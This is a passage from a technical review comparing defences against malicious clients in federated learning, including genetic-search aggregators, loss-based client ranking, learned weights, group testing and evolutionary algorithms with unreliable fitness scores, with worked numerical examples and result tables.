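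The p-values also appear to lack the Bonferroni correction reported in the study. Running several tests raises the chance of at least one false positive, so this correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. FedGP is compared with three other methods, so the smallest corrected value would be about 0.006, but 0.002 appears throughout the table. After correction for three tests, FedGP's lead over FedNova is significant in eight of the 12 attack scenarios and in neither of the two scenarios without an attack.

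The evidence that FedGP resists these attacks better than plain averaging is strong. The evidence that it beats FedNova is good for noise and weaker for label flipping. These p-values don't measure the size of the lead, so a method that wins by half a point in all ten repetitions gets the same p-value as one that wins by 50 points.

### The missing comparison with robust aggregators

None of the three methods compared with FedGP is a defence against malicious clients. FedAvg is plain averaging. FedProx adds a penalty to client training, which a malicious client can ignore. FedNova corrects for differences in the number of training steps, which doesn't help against a client that sends noise. Pacioni and colleagues conclude that FedGP's stability is "unattainable by conventional aggregation strategies", but they didn't test the median, trimmed mean or Krum.

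Those rules could well have passed the same tests. All three rules can tolerate three attackers among ten clients, and most of the attacks were of the crude kind that such rules can handle, according to Zhang and colleagues.

The noise must have been large, although the study doesn't give its size. Averaging ten models divides one client's noise by ten. If the averaged model's accuracy still fell almost to random guessing, the noisy client's parameters must have been very far from the other clients', which makes them easy for a rule such as Krum to reject.

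Sign flipping may have been just as easy to counter. The study also calls this attack "parameter inversion", which suggests that a malicious client flipped the sign of its whole model, not just of the change since the last round. Suppose seven honest clients all send 1.0 for some parameter and three attackers send −1.0. The mean of the ten values is 0.4, but the median is still 1.0.

However, the statistical rules might have performed poorly on the uneven data, as the median and Krum did under sign flipping in the tests by Ergisi and colleagues. FedGP may have an advantage in such conditions because it can check whether an unusual client improves the model. None of the FedGP studies includes the direct comparison needed to settle this.

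FedGP was also the only method that used the validation subset to decide how to combine the models. The other three use fixed formulas that don't depend on validation accuracy. A fair test of the genetic search would give another method the same validation images. Zeno would have been a natural choice, since it was on the original list of planned comparisons, but the 2026 study leaves it out.

With clean validation data, these particular attacks may not require much evolution. Suppose the 50 starting trees each consist of one randomly chosen function, and that the mean and median each take three random clients. Two of the eight functions are the mean and the median, so about a quarter of the trees use one of them. If three of the ten clients are malicious, the chance that three random leaves are all honest is

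$$0.7^3 \approx 0.34$$

That leaves about four trees out of 50 that, before any crossover or mutation, average only honest clients or take their median. FedGP's starting trees can be deeper, so the number may be different. Even so, picking the best of a few hundred random trees might do nearly as well as ten generations of evolution, and the study didn't test this.

The study also does not show which formulas the search chose under attack. Pacioni and colleagues infer from the steady accuracy that FedGP filters out malicious updates without penalising honest clients. The accuracy supports the claim about malicious updates but not the one about honest clients. A formula that used two good clients and left out the other eight could also score well, as the printed tree from 2025 suggests. They could check this by counting the malicious and honest clients in each winning tree, although a malicious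 client inside a median may do no harm.

The study also tested no backdoors, no optimised attacks such as ALIE or Min-Max, and no attackers that adapted to FedGP. Training lasted only five rounds, so the study could not test a client that behaves well for 50 rounds and then attacks. Pacioni and colleagues name only one limitation, which is that FedGP requires much more computation.

One of their proposals for reducing that cost is to evolve a formula in the first round and reuse it in later rounds. This could weaken the defence, because an attacker could behave honestly in the first round, be included in the formula and then send anything. If the formula were a mean, nothing would limit the damage. They also suggest using the old formula only as a starting point for the next search, which would avoid this problem because the server would still test each formula on the new updates.

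### Choosing among existing rules

A genetic search can also choose among rules that researchers already understand. Pang, Ergetu and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Automating Aggregation Strategy Selection in Federated Learning*. Each candidate is an existing rule with its settings, for example Krum with one assumed attacker and three clients to keep. Because the options include robust aggregators, the results also give some idea of what those rules can contribute.

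The search tests only eight candidates:

1. The server picks four rules at random, each with random settings.
2. It trains a complete federated model with each one. The fitness is the accuracy across the clients, weighted by dataset size and averaged over the last five rounds.
3. It makes four new candidates by changing the settings of the best two slightly. Whole-number settings change by at most 1 and the others by at most 0.1.
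4. It trains a model with each of these and keeps the best of all eight candidates for the real training.

The search has no crossover, and mutation never changes one rule into another, so the search amounts to a small random sample followed by fine-tuning. If the best rule isn't among the first four candidates, the search can't find it. With eight equally likely rules, for instance, the chance of missing any particular one would be $(7/8)^4$, or about 59%.

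Pang and colleagues tested the method with four clients on the NASA Bearing dataset, where the model uses vibration readings to predict whether a bearing is healthy or faulty. In the label-poisoning scenario, one client had all its labels flipped. In the corrupted-client scenario, one client had both flipped labels and noise in its readings.

They compared the genetic search with FedAvg and with two other ways of choosing a rule. One was a longer search of 50 trials using Optuna, a standard tool for tuning settings. The other used a large language model, GPT-4.1, which received a short description of the clients' data and recommended a rule in one attempt. These are the average accuracies over ten runs, with standard deviations:

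| Method | Label poisoning | Corrupted client |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.554 ± 0.026 | 0.595 ± 0.020 |
| Language model, one attempt | 0.609 ± 0.018 | 0.627 ± 0.022 |
| Genetic search, 8 trials | 0.622 ± 0.020 | 0.612 ± 0.020 |
| Best of 50 trials | 0.606 ± 0.017 | 0.606 ± 0.026 |

Under label poisoning, the genetic search was almost seven points more accurate than FedAvg, well beyond the variation between runs. With the corrupted client, the gain was less than two points, about the size of the standard deviation, so it may be partly due to chance. The language model did better than the genetic search in that scenario, using one attempt instead of eight.

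In both scenarios, the best of 50 trials scored lower than the best of eight. A longer search should usually do at least as well, so differences of one or two points here probably reflect random variation.

In the 50 trials, the median was consistently the best rule with the corrupted client, and Krum was clearly the best under label poisoning, even though its guarantee doesn't cover one attacker among four clients. Existing robust aggregators therefore gave the most protection in both scenarios, which makes their absence from the FedGP experiments more serious.

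The accuracies may look lower than they should because of how Pang and colleagues measured them. The score covers all the clients, and they don't mention leaving out the malicious one. If its test labels were flipped too, a better model would do worse on them. With clean IID data, FedAvg reached an accuracy of about 0.725. If the four clients had equal amounts of data, a model that good would score

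$$0.75 \times 0.725 + 0.25 \times 0.275 \approx 0.61$$

under label poisoning. The genetic search reached 0.622, so it may have chosen rules that removed nearly all the damage.

The same scoring method would be vulnerable to a deliberate attacker, because the fitness depends on the clients' own data and the server has no trusted validation set. Pang and colleagues considered testing every client's model on shared data to detect outliers, but rejected the idea as unrealistic and too slow. In a real federation, the clients would normally have to report their own accuracy. A malicious client with a quarter of the data could report 100% when the server tries FedAvg and 0% when it tries Krum. This would shift the comparison by up to 25 points in FedAvg's favour, far more than the seven points that separated FedAvg from the best rules.

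An attacker could also behave honestly during all eight trials and attack only in the real training. The search would then not favour robust rules, and the server would use the selected rule throughout training. FedGP is less exposed to this attack when it evolves a new formula in every round, because it tests the updates it is about to combine.

Pang and colleagues also ran their method on CIFAR-10 with up to 100 clients and three degrees of unevenness. The genetic search was the most accurate method at every size, and its lead over FedAvg and the language model grew with the number of clients. None of those clients was malicious, and the attack results come only from the bearing data, where one of the four clients was malicious.

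## Do non-evolutionary ways of scoring clients do as well?

FedGP's success under attack may come mostly from its clean validation images rather than its search. A server that can measure which models are good might only need to average the best ones, and several simpler methods do roughly that. One of these, FedGreed, kept useful accuracy in several tests with eight of ten clients malicious. But neither the FedGP studies nor the papers on these simpler methods compare an evolutionary search with a ranking on the same validation data, so they don't show how much the search adds.

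### Separating the search from the validation data

The missing experiment is easy to design. Researchers would keep the clients' data, the attacks and the validation images the same, and change only how the server chooses updates:

| Version | Uses validation images? | How the server chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum or median | No | Fixed formula |
| Ranking | Yes | Sorts clients by loss and averages the best |
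| Random search | Yes | Best of 500 random subsets |
| Genetic algorithm | Yes | Best of 500 evolved subsets |
| Exhaustive search | Yes | Best of all subsets |

If ranking did much better than the fixed formulas, the gain would come from using the validation images. The genetic algorithm would have to beat both ranking and random search to justify its extra complexity. Exhaustive search would show how much better the selection could get. With ten clients, as in the FedGP attack tests, it needs 1,023 evaluations per round, only about twice as many as FedGP uses. FedGP evolves formulas, so testing it would also require a comparison with a version that picks the best of 500 random formulas.

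The final accuracy would have to come from separate images, because a long search benefits more from lucky validation scores than a ranking does.

The closest existing comparison, in *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), doesn't include an evolutionary method. It compares two ways of using a server's validation data. The simpler one, LFR, drops a fixed share of clients with the highest loss. FedVal scores clients label by label and gives more weight to those that help with labels the model handles badly. On unevenly divided CIFAR-10, with 10% of clients running an optimised attack, FedVal was only slightly more accurate than LFR. When the server also limited the size of updates and added noise for privacy, the two were about equal. In that test, ranking clients by loss therefore gave most of the benefit.

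FedVal beat LFR more clearly on FEMNIST, but LFR's validation set there had a different mix of labels. LFR also needs a good estimate of the number of attackers. It was set to drop 40% of clients and failed when 40% were malicious, probably because a random sample of clients often contains a higher share of attackers than the overall 40%. FedVal still worked when 80% of clients were malicious.

### FedGreed, step by step

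FedGreed decides for itself how many clients to keep. In each round, the server:

1. measures the loss of each client's model on its trusted data;
2. sorts the models from lowest loss to highest;
3. takes the best model as the starting average;
4. adds the next model in the list to the average;
5. keeps the new average and returns to step 4 if the loss fell, or otherwise goes back to the previous average and stops.

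When the server tries the $j$-th model in the list, $x_{(j)}$, the new average is

$$x^{\text{test}} = \frac{j-1}{j}\,x^{\text{aux}} + \frac{1}{j}\,x_{(j)}$$

where $x^{\text{aux}}$ is the average of the $j-1$ models already accepted. All the accepted clients therefore count equally.

The result can never have a higher loss on the trusted data than the best single model, so as long as one client is honest, it is at least as good on that data as the honest client's model. The server doesn't need to know how many attackers there are.

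Kritharakis and colleagues also describe FedGreed as choosing the best of $N$ averages: the top model alone, the top two, and so on up to all $N$. The algorithm's steps can miss the best of these because they stop at the first model that doesn't lower the loss. In the earlier example with clients at 1.3, 1.4 and 0.5, they stop after the first client, with a loss of 0.09. If the server checked every average, it would keep all three clients, with a loss of 0.0044. The best subset had a loss of 0.0025, so this small change closes most of the gap between 0.09 and the best possible loss.

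### How FedGreed did under attack

The FedGreed tests used ten clients, of which three, five or eight were malicious. Training lasted 50 rounds and the attacks began in the tenth. In the label-flipping attack, the malicious clients relabelled every class, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. In the noise attack, they trained honestly and then added random numbers to their updates. The server used half of the test set to choose clients and the other half to measure accuracy.

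These are the average accuracies after the attack began, over three runs with mildly uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 1):

| Dataset and attack | Malicious clients | FedGreed | Multi-Krum | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, label flipping | 3 | 63.2% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| | 8 | 52.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 8.6% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 3 | 63.4% | 63.4% | 52.5% | 14.3% | 12.8% |
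| | 8 | 32.8% | 10.2% | 10.3% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, label flipping | 3 | 87.3% | 73.3% | 75.3% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| | 8 | 82.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, noise | 3 | 87.7% | 87.6% | 75.8% | 81.6% | 48.2% |
| | 8 | 83.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| MNIST, label flipping | 3 | 97.9% | 97.2% | 92.3% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
| | 8 | 96.8% | 32.4% | 31.4% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
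| MNIST, noise | 3 | 98.1% | 98.2% | 92.4% | 97.0% | 36.7% |
| | 8 | 96.9% | 39.3% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 10.5% |

With eight attackers, FedGreed was far ahead in every test. The statistical rules were bound to do poorly because they rely on an honest majority. These results are good evidence that trusted data can protect a model when most clients are malicious, but they don't show that FedGreed is a better choice when there are few attackers.

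The tests with three attackers are fairer, and in them FedGreed's advantage depends on the attack. Under noise, Multi-Krum matched FedGreed on all three datasets without trusted data, although it was told the exact number of attackers. Under label flipping, FedGreed beat the best statistical rule by about seven points on CIFAR-10, five on Fashion-MNIST and less than one on MNIST. The trimmed mean might have done better with a different setting, because it dropped only two values from each end when there were three attackers.

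An earlier method from the same group shows a similar pattern. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) split the clients into two groups by their loss on trusted data and averaged the updates from the group with lower losses. In tests on IID data with five of ten clients malicious, the method was within half a point of Multi-Krum on every dataset under noise and sign flipping. Under label flipping, the two were about level on CIFAR-10, but on Fashion-MNIST the clustering method reached 88.7% and Multi-Krum only 43.1%. The label flippers had all learned the same mistake, so their updates were similar, and Multi-Krum favours similar updates.

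FedGP's tests also used noise, sign flipping and label flipping. On fairly even data, a server can apparently resist noise and sign flipping without a search or trusted data, if it knows roughly how many attackers to expect. However, FedGP's data was uneven, and FedGreed had trouble with uneven data.

### When a search could beat a ranking

These are the FedGreed results with three attackers and highly uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1):

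| Dataset and attack | FedGreed | Multi-Krum | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, label flipping | 43.5% | 23.2% | 16.4% | 32.5% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 10.2% | 23.8% | 16.0% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, label flipping | 77.8% | 59.8% | 23.5% | 73.0% | 75.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, noise | 19.4% | 79.8% | 31.4% | 64.8% | 43.7% |
| MNIST, label flipping | 95.8% | 59.4% | 30.1% | 85.2% | 86.9% |
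| MNIST, noise | 95.5% | 92.3% | 33.6% | 88.6% | 15.5% |

FedGreed still performed best under label flipping, but noise reduced its accuracy to chance on CIFAR-10 and to 19.4% on Fashion-MNIST. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that when clients have very different data, even the best single model may be poor, so a malicious model can score as well as the honest ones.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. A model that has learned nothing and gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3. Now take an honest client that has seen only two classes. Suppose its model classifies those two perfectly, but gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1% on images from the other eight. If the validation set is balanced, its loss is

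$$0.8 \times (-\ln 0.001) \approx 5.5$$

A ranking by loss would put the model that has learned nothing first.

Yet an average of such honest models can be good, because each can recognise classes that the others can't. With no attack, plain averaging reached 82.3% accuracy on the same highly uneven Fashion-MNIST data. The average of the seven honest models would probably have scored well on the server's trusted images, but FedGreed never tested that combination.

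A small example shows how a search over subsets could help. Suppose the ideal value of a parameter is 1 and the loss is again the squared distance from it. Two honest clients propose 3.0 and −1.1, and an attacker proposes 2.5. The honest clients are individually worse than the attacker, but their errors nearly cancel:

| Clients kept | Average | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Honest client A | 3.0 | 4.00 |
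| Honest client B | −1.1 | 4.41 |
| Attacker and A | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| Attacker and B | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| All three | 1.47 | 0.22 |

FedGreed starts with the attacker. Adding A raises the loss from 2.25 to 3.06, so FedGreed stops and uses the attacker's value alone. Even if it checked every average in its list, it would keep all three clients. A search over subsets can find the pair A and B.

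The server could also search without evolution, by starting with all three clients and repeatedly dropping the one whose removal lowers the loss most. Dropping the attacker reduces the loss from 0.22 to 0.0025, and dropping anyone else after that would raise it. This method could fail if there were so many attackers that removing one made no visible difference, but a genetic algorithm can get stuck for the same reason. Simple ranking leaves the most room for improvement on highly uneven data, so a comparison on such data should include both this method and a genetic algorithm.

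### Learning the weights

Other methods give each client a weight and adjust the weights as training goes on. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, treat the weights $w_i$ as something to learn along with the model parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_i(\theta)$$

Here $f_i$ is client $i$'s loss. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, no weight can exceed a cap $t$, and at most $s$ clients can have nonzero weight. With $b$ attackers, setting $s = n-b$ and $t = 1/(n-b)$ forces the server to choose $n-b$ clients and weight them equally, as a mask does.

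The method, called FedLAW, needs two exchanges with the clients per round. First, the clients send their gradients and the server uses the current weights to build a trial model. The clients then report their losses and gradients for the trial model, and the server calculates a new score for each client:

$$h_i = w_i + \alpha\beta \Big\langle g_i,\; \sum_j w_j \tilde g_j \Big\rangle - \beta f_i$$

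In this formula, $g_i$ is the client's first gradient, $\tilde g_j$ are the gradients for the trial model, $f_i$ is the reported loss, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The angle brackets measure how closely two directions agree. A client's score rises if its gradient points the same way as the weighted average, and falls if its loss is high. The server keeps the $s$ clients with the highest scores and adjusts their weights to fit the limits.

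FedLAW needs no trusted validation set, because the clients report the losses. A malicious client can report a loss of zero, but the cap limits the weight it can gain. An honest client with difficult data, such as the children's hospital, may be given less weight because its true loss is high.

Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 clients, up to 80 of them malicious. With 80 label flippers on moderately uneven CIFAR-10, it reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the best of the other defences. Bulyan is a weak benchmark with 80 attackers, however, because its guarantee covers at most 49 among 200 clients. With more uneven data and 80 clients that reversed their gradients, FedLAW's lead was smaller, at 59.4% to 56.2%. Under ALIE, it roughly matched the strongest rivals.

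*Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, describes AdaAggRL, a method that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. The method relies on the observation that an honest client's data stays much the same from round to round. The server reconstructs images that could have produced each update. It compares these with images reconstructed from the client's earlier updates and from other clients' updates, and also scores how well the reconstruction worked.

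The program then sets how much each score counts and the cut-off below which a client gets no weight. Clients that repeatedly fall below the cut-off have less influence in later rounds. The server needs no clean data to score the clients, but training the program still requires some way to measure the shared model's loss, because the program's reward is the fall in that loss.

With 20 of 100 clients malicious, AdaAggRL reached about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under all four attacks tested. Three of the attacks follow hand-written rules, and against these AdaAggRL beat the best rival defence by one to three points. The fourth attack uses reinforcement learning to design its updates. Against it, AdaAggRL reached 75.3%, FLTrust 64.5% and the other four defences 11.5% or less.

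The tests covered only attackers that write their updates directly. A client that flips labels trains on the same images every round, so its reconstructed data may look as stable as an honest client's.

### Testing clients in groups

To rank clients, the server must see each update separately, which secure aggregation prevents. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by testing groups of clients. The idea comes from medical screening, where a laboratory can mix several people's samples and test the mixture once. If the test is negative, everyone in the group is clear.

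Suppose clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 form another. The server has access only to each group's combined model. If the first model does badly on validation data and the second does well, clients 2, 3 and 5 are probably honest, and the attacker is probably client 1 or 4. More groups would narrow this down further. FedGT also allows for wrong test results by calculating how likely each client is to be malicious.

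The main experiments placed 15 clients in eight overlapping groups of four and used 100 validation images. One version of FedGT estimated the number of attackers and removed that many clients, and the other removed every client whose estimated risk was above a cut-off. The baseline was the geometric median, a robust aggregator that works with secure aggregation.

In one attack, malicious clients labelled horses in CIFAR-10 as deer. In another, they labelled melanomas as harmless moles in ISIC2019, a collection of skin images that was unevenly divided among the clients. These are the results with five attackers:

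| Method | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, accuracy | ISIC2019, attack success | ISIC2019, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.4% | 78.1% | 38.7% | 60.3% |
| Geometric median | 25.2% | 79.7% | 38.5% | 61.7% |
| FedGT, estimated number | 18.6% | 79.5% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| FedGT, risk cut-off | 5.3% | 76.5% | 17.7% | 54.9% |
| Only the attackers removed | 3.7% | 80.5% | 20.0% | 61.0% |

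The version with a risk cut-off stopped the most attacks, but it also removed too many honest clients, which lowered accuracy on ISIC2019 by about six points compared with removing only the attackers. When attackers instead shifted every label by one, the geometric median did as well as FedGT on CIFAR-10 with up to four attackers and better with five.

Like a genetic algorithm, FedGT evaluates combinations of clients, but it chooses the combinations in advance and needs only eight tests. Xhemrishi and colleagues ran those tests in a single round (the fifth on CIFAR-10 and ISIC2019), so a client that began attacking in the sixth would not have been detected. Testing in every round would fix this but require more communication.

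### Comparing results across papers

It would be a mistake to rank these methods by their reported accuracies, because the tests were so different:

| Method | Clients | Malicious | Clean data for choosing clients | When accuracy was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedGreed | 10 | 3 to 8 | Half of the test set | Average of all rounds after the attack began |
| FedLAW | 200 | 20 to 80 | None | During and after 200 rounds on MNIST |
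| AdaAggRL | 100 | 20 | None | After 500 rounds in the main tests |
| FedGT | 15 | 0 to 5 | 100 images | After 10 to 40 rounds |

Even tests with the same dataset and attack name can differ. With no attack, plain averaging scored about 65% on CIFAR-10 in the FedGreed tests with mildly uneven data and about 82% in the FedGT tests, which used IID data and a larger network. "Label flipping" changed every label in the FedGreed tests but only the horse labels in the FedGT tests. FedLAW's 70.5% under label flipping therefore doesn't show that it is better than FedGreed, which scored 63.2% with three attackers.

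FedVal's results varied widely between tests. In its own paper, it coped with 80% of clients being malicious. Wang and colleagues later tested it on CIFAR-10 over 100 rounds, and its accuracy was 60.5% under one attack, 43.4% under another and close to random guessing under the other two. Their own method, AdaAggRL, scored about 70% under all four. Wang and colleagues were promoting AdaAggRL, and other settings might have helped FedVal, but the gap is much larger than most of the leads these papers report.

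## When can a fitness score be fooled, and what guarantees exist?

A genetic search picks the candidate with the best score, so it protects the model only against harm that lowers the score. Running the search for longer doesn't help with harm the score can't detect, and makes it more likely that the winner scored well by chance. Researchers have proved that some related methods withstand malicious participants, but there appears to be no such proof for genetic selection of client updates.

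### Harm that the score doesn't measure

Suppose two masks differ only in whether they keep client 5, which has planted a backdoor. The model classifies 450 of 500 validation images correctly with or without client 5, because none of the images carries the trigger. The two masks have the same fitness, so one survives by chance. If client 5 also trained on useful images, its mask might get 455 right, and the search would favour the model with the backdoor.

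The server can't test for the backdoor directly because only the attacker knows the trigger. Some backdoors have no artificial trigger. Zhang and colleagues describe "edge-case" backdoors, which affect rare but natural inputs that ordinary test data is unlikely to contain. One example uses digits from historical documents against a model trained on MNIST. A larger validation set from MNIST would still not contain such digits.

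A validation set can also mislead the search when every client is honest. Suppose that 10% of a federation's patients are children, but the server's validation set contains only adults:

| Model | Accuracy on adults | Accuracy on children | True overall accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's hospital kept | 89% | 80% | 88.1% | 89% |
| Children's hospital dropped | 90% | 50% | 86.0% | 90% |

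The search drops the hospital because doing so gains one point on adults, but the model loses 30 points on children. The better model, which keeps the hospital, would score higher only if children made up more than about 3% of the validation set.

FedGP's validation images cover every class, but a set can include every disease and still leave out a group of patients. In the FedGP attack tests, Pacioni and colleagues drew the server's images from the same collection as the clients' images, so they didn't test what happens when the server's set lacks a group of patients that the clients' data includes.

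If the clients calculate the scores, as in GAFL, an attacker can lie about them. The server could ask several clients to score each candidate and take the median. If five clients report accuracies of 82%, 80%, 79%, 81% and 0%, the mean is 64.4% but the median is 80%. However, a children's hospital might honestly report a very low accuracy for a model that fails on children, and taking the median would discard that report too.

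An adaptive attacker can target the fitness score directly by doing harm that leaves validation accuracy unchanged or lowers it too little for the server to notice. Keeping the validation images secret gives limited protection, because an attacker with similar images can estimate the score. Attackers already tailor their updates to rules such as Krum, but the experiments on GAFL, FLOwGA, EvoCSFL and FedGP included no attack tailored to the fitness score.

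The score still limits the attacker, because an update that ruins overall accuracy will lose to one that doesn't, provided the search finds a better combination.

### How luck picks the winner

Even a representative validation set gives a score with some random error. If a model's true accuracy is 80% and the server tests it on 500 random images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

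or 1.8 percentage points. For a single model, the error is about as likely to be positive as negative. But the search keeps the highest score, which favours candidates with positive errors. Statisticians call this selection bias. If all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner looks better than it is by about this much:

| Candidates | Average excess in the winner's score |
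|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points |
| 50 | 4.0 points |
| 500 | 5.4 points |

The winner of 500 would therefore appear to be 85.4% accurate, although it is no better than the others.

Real candidates overlap, so their errors are correlated. An unusually hard image lowers most of their scores together, so it has little effect on which one wins. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, to 2.7 points for 500 candidates.

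An inflated score is harmless if the candidates are equally good, but luck can also hide a small amount of damage. Suppose 10 masks exclude every attacker and have a true accuracy of 80%, while 490 masks include an attacker and have a true accuracy of 79%. If their errors are independent, the best clean mask will score about 82.8% on average and the best poisoned mask about 84.5%, because there are far more poisoned masks. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the best poisoned mask still scores higher, at 81.8% compared with 81.4%.

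Evolution should gradually increase the share of clean masks, but a difference of one point makes selection weak. In a tournament between one clean and one poisoned mask, the poisoned one would win about 35% of the time if their errors were independent and 22% if the errors had a correlation of 0.75.

### Remedies for selection bias

A server can reserve a second holdout, a set of images that the search never uses, and test only the winner on it. This test gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's accuracy, so the server can check whether the evolved model beats a simpler one, such as the median. It doesn't show whether another candidate would have been better. If the server instead tests five equally good finalists on 500 new images and keeps the best, some of the bias returns, up to about 2.1 points. Reusing the second holdout in every round also makes the estimate less reliable, because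 earlier results influence later models.

Using fresh validation images in each round prevents the search from repeatedly exploiting the same chance quirks. The bias within each round remains, and 100 rounds with 500 images each would need 50,000 labelled images. If the images also change between generations and the server compares an old mask's stored score with a new mask's score, the comparison is less reliable because the two errors are no longer correlated.

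Testing the same model again on the same images gives the same score, but averaging scores from new images reduces the error. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that some simple search methods can tolerate a constant fraction of wrong evaluations if they keep each parent's original score. It also shows that re-evaluating the parent every time can hurt the search, because an unlucky score can make a good parent lose to a worse child, which happens often near the best solution. The proofs concern random errors in simple searches. Keeping the original scores also doesn't correct the winner's inflated score, so a second holdout would still be useful.

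These remedies address only random error. Testing on ten times as many adults would measure accuracy on adults more precisely, but it still would not measure accuracy on children.

### When the machines running the search cheat

Other research studies genetic algorithms that run on many computers, some of which may be malicious. For example, an organisation might ask volunteers' computers to calculate the fitness of its candidates. *Convergence Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Crash-Faults and Cheaters* (Muszynski, Varrette and Bouvry, 2012) examines whether such a search still converges when machines crash or cheat.

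Cotta (2023), in *On the Performance of Evolutionary Algorithms with Unreliable Fitness Information*, measured the damage false scores do. His algorithm, similar to the earlier pseudocode, evolved 100 candidates of 100 bits each. Each evaluation returned a false score with a fixed probability, and the experiments covered probabilities from 0 to 50%.

Cotta defined two kinds of cheater. A "randomizer" returns a score unrelated to the truth, perhaps to get credit without doing the work. An "inverter" makes good candidates look bad and bad ones look good. For example, if the scores so far range from 40 to 90, an inverter reports a true score of 88 as 42.

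The main results concern inverters on two standard test problems, OneMax and LeadingOnes. In OneMax, the score is the number of 1s in the candidate, so each bit contributes independently. The algorithm still found good solutions except at extreme rates of cheating, but at the higher rates it needed up to nearly ten times as many evaluations. In LeadingOnes, the score is the number of 1s before the first 0, so a bit counts only if all the bits before it are right. With any cheating, the algorithm no longer found the best solution consistently, and its results got worse as cheating increased.

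*Enhancing Evolutionary Optimization Performance Under Byzantine Fault Conditions* (2023), also by Cotta, tests redundancy as a defence, with several machines evaluating the same candidate. Averaging their scores worked well against milder cheating, while majority voting was better in more hostile conditions. If two machines report 88 and an inverter reports 42, the average is about 73 but the majority answer is 88.

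Voting takes more computation and can still fail. If each evaluation independently has a 20% chance of being false, a vote among three machines gives the wrong answer about 10% of the time when the false scores agree. Five machines reduce this to about 6%. Voting doesn't help if each evaluation has a 50% chance of being false.

*Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms with Adversarial Corruption* (2025) considers an attacker who corrupts candidates as machines exchange them. For OneMax, it proves a limit on how much such an attacker can slow down a search that always keeps its best solution. For a search that replaces the parent every time, it proves that a strong enough attacker can prevent efficient progress. But in experiments on MaxCut, a problem about splitting a network into two parts, the search that replaces the parent was more robust, so robustness depends on the problem as well as the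 algorithm.

### Checking proposals instead of trusting them

Kucharavy, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Resilient Learning Beyond Gradients*, designed a way to train a model by evolutionary search when some of the machines are malicious. The machines don't send gradients. Each one adds small random changes to the current model until it finds a version with a lower loss, and then the group proceeds as follows:

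1. The machine broadcasts the random seed that produced the change. A seed takes fewer than 16 bytes, however large the model is.
2. The others use the seed to recreate the changed model.
3. They measure its loss themselves and accept the change only if the loss has fallen by enough.
4. They all move to the new model and continue the search from there.

The broadcast system delivers all messages to the honest machines in the same order, so they always agree on the model. A machine that proposes a false improvement gains nothing, and the others can ban it.

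Checking a proposal takes a single forward pass, which runs the model on the data without training it. A gradient is much harder to check because another machine would have to repeat the whole calculation.

Kucharavy and colleagues prove that this search keeps the tolerance to malicious machines of the broadcast system it uses. They also limit the chance that the group accepts one improvement while a better one is about to arrive. This chance is at most

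$$\frac{\Delta\,|\Pi|}{N\,T}$$

where $\Delta$ is the time a broadcast takes, $|\Pi|$ is the number of machines, $N$ is the expected number of attempts per improvement and $T$ is the time per attempt. If 20 machines each make one attempt per second and a broadcast takes half a second, they make about ten attempts during the broadcast. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the chance is at most 1%.

The paper contains proofs and pseudocode but no experiments. It also assumes that every machine has all the training data, which rules out ordinary federated learning. Kucharavy and colleagues suggest that machines with different data could each test a proposal and accept it if enough of them approve, but they leave this for future work. With that approach, the other machines could again outvote an honest children's hospital.

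The same assumption separates all this research from defences such as FedGP. Cotta tries to find a candidate's true score when some machines report false ones. Repeating the calculation solves this problem because honest machines get the same answer. In FedGP, the server measures the score itself and can trust the measurement, but the updates it combines may be malicious. If ten honest machines tested a backdoored model on the same clean images, they would all find it accurate. Repeating the test would not reveal the backdoor, because accuracy on clean images does not measure it.

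### A swarm method with a proof

García Trillos, Akash and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Diverse Attacks in Federated Learning Through Consensus-Based Bi-Level Optimization*, come closer to a guarantee for evolutionary defences. They study CB²O, a swarm method with no central server in which each participant, or agent, has its own model. CB²O scores models on the ordinary loss $L$ and on a robustness score $G$ that the designer chooses to expose a particular kind of attack. Lower is better for both. The goal is to find the model with the lowest $G$ among those with the lowest possible $L$.

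At each step, an honest agent selects the fraction $\beta$ of models with the lowest loss. It then calculates a weighted average of this group, $Q$:

$$m = \frac{\sum_{i \in Q} e^{-\alpha G(\theta_i)}\,\theta_i}{\sum_{i \in Q} e^{-\alpha G(\theta_i)}}$$

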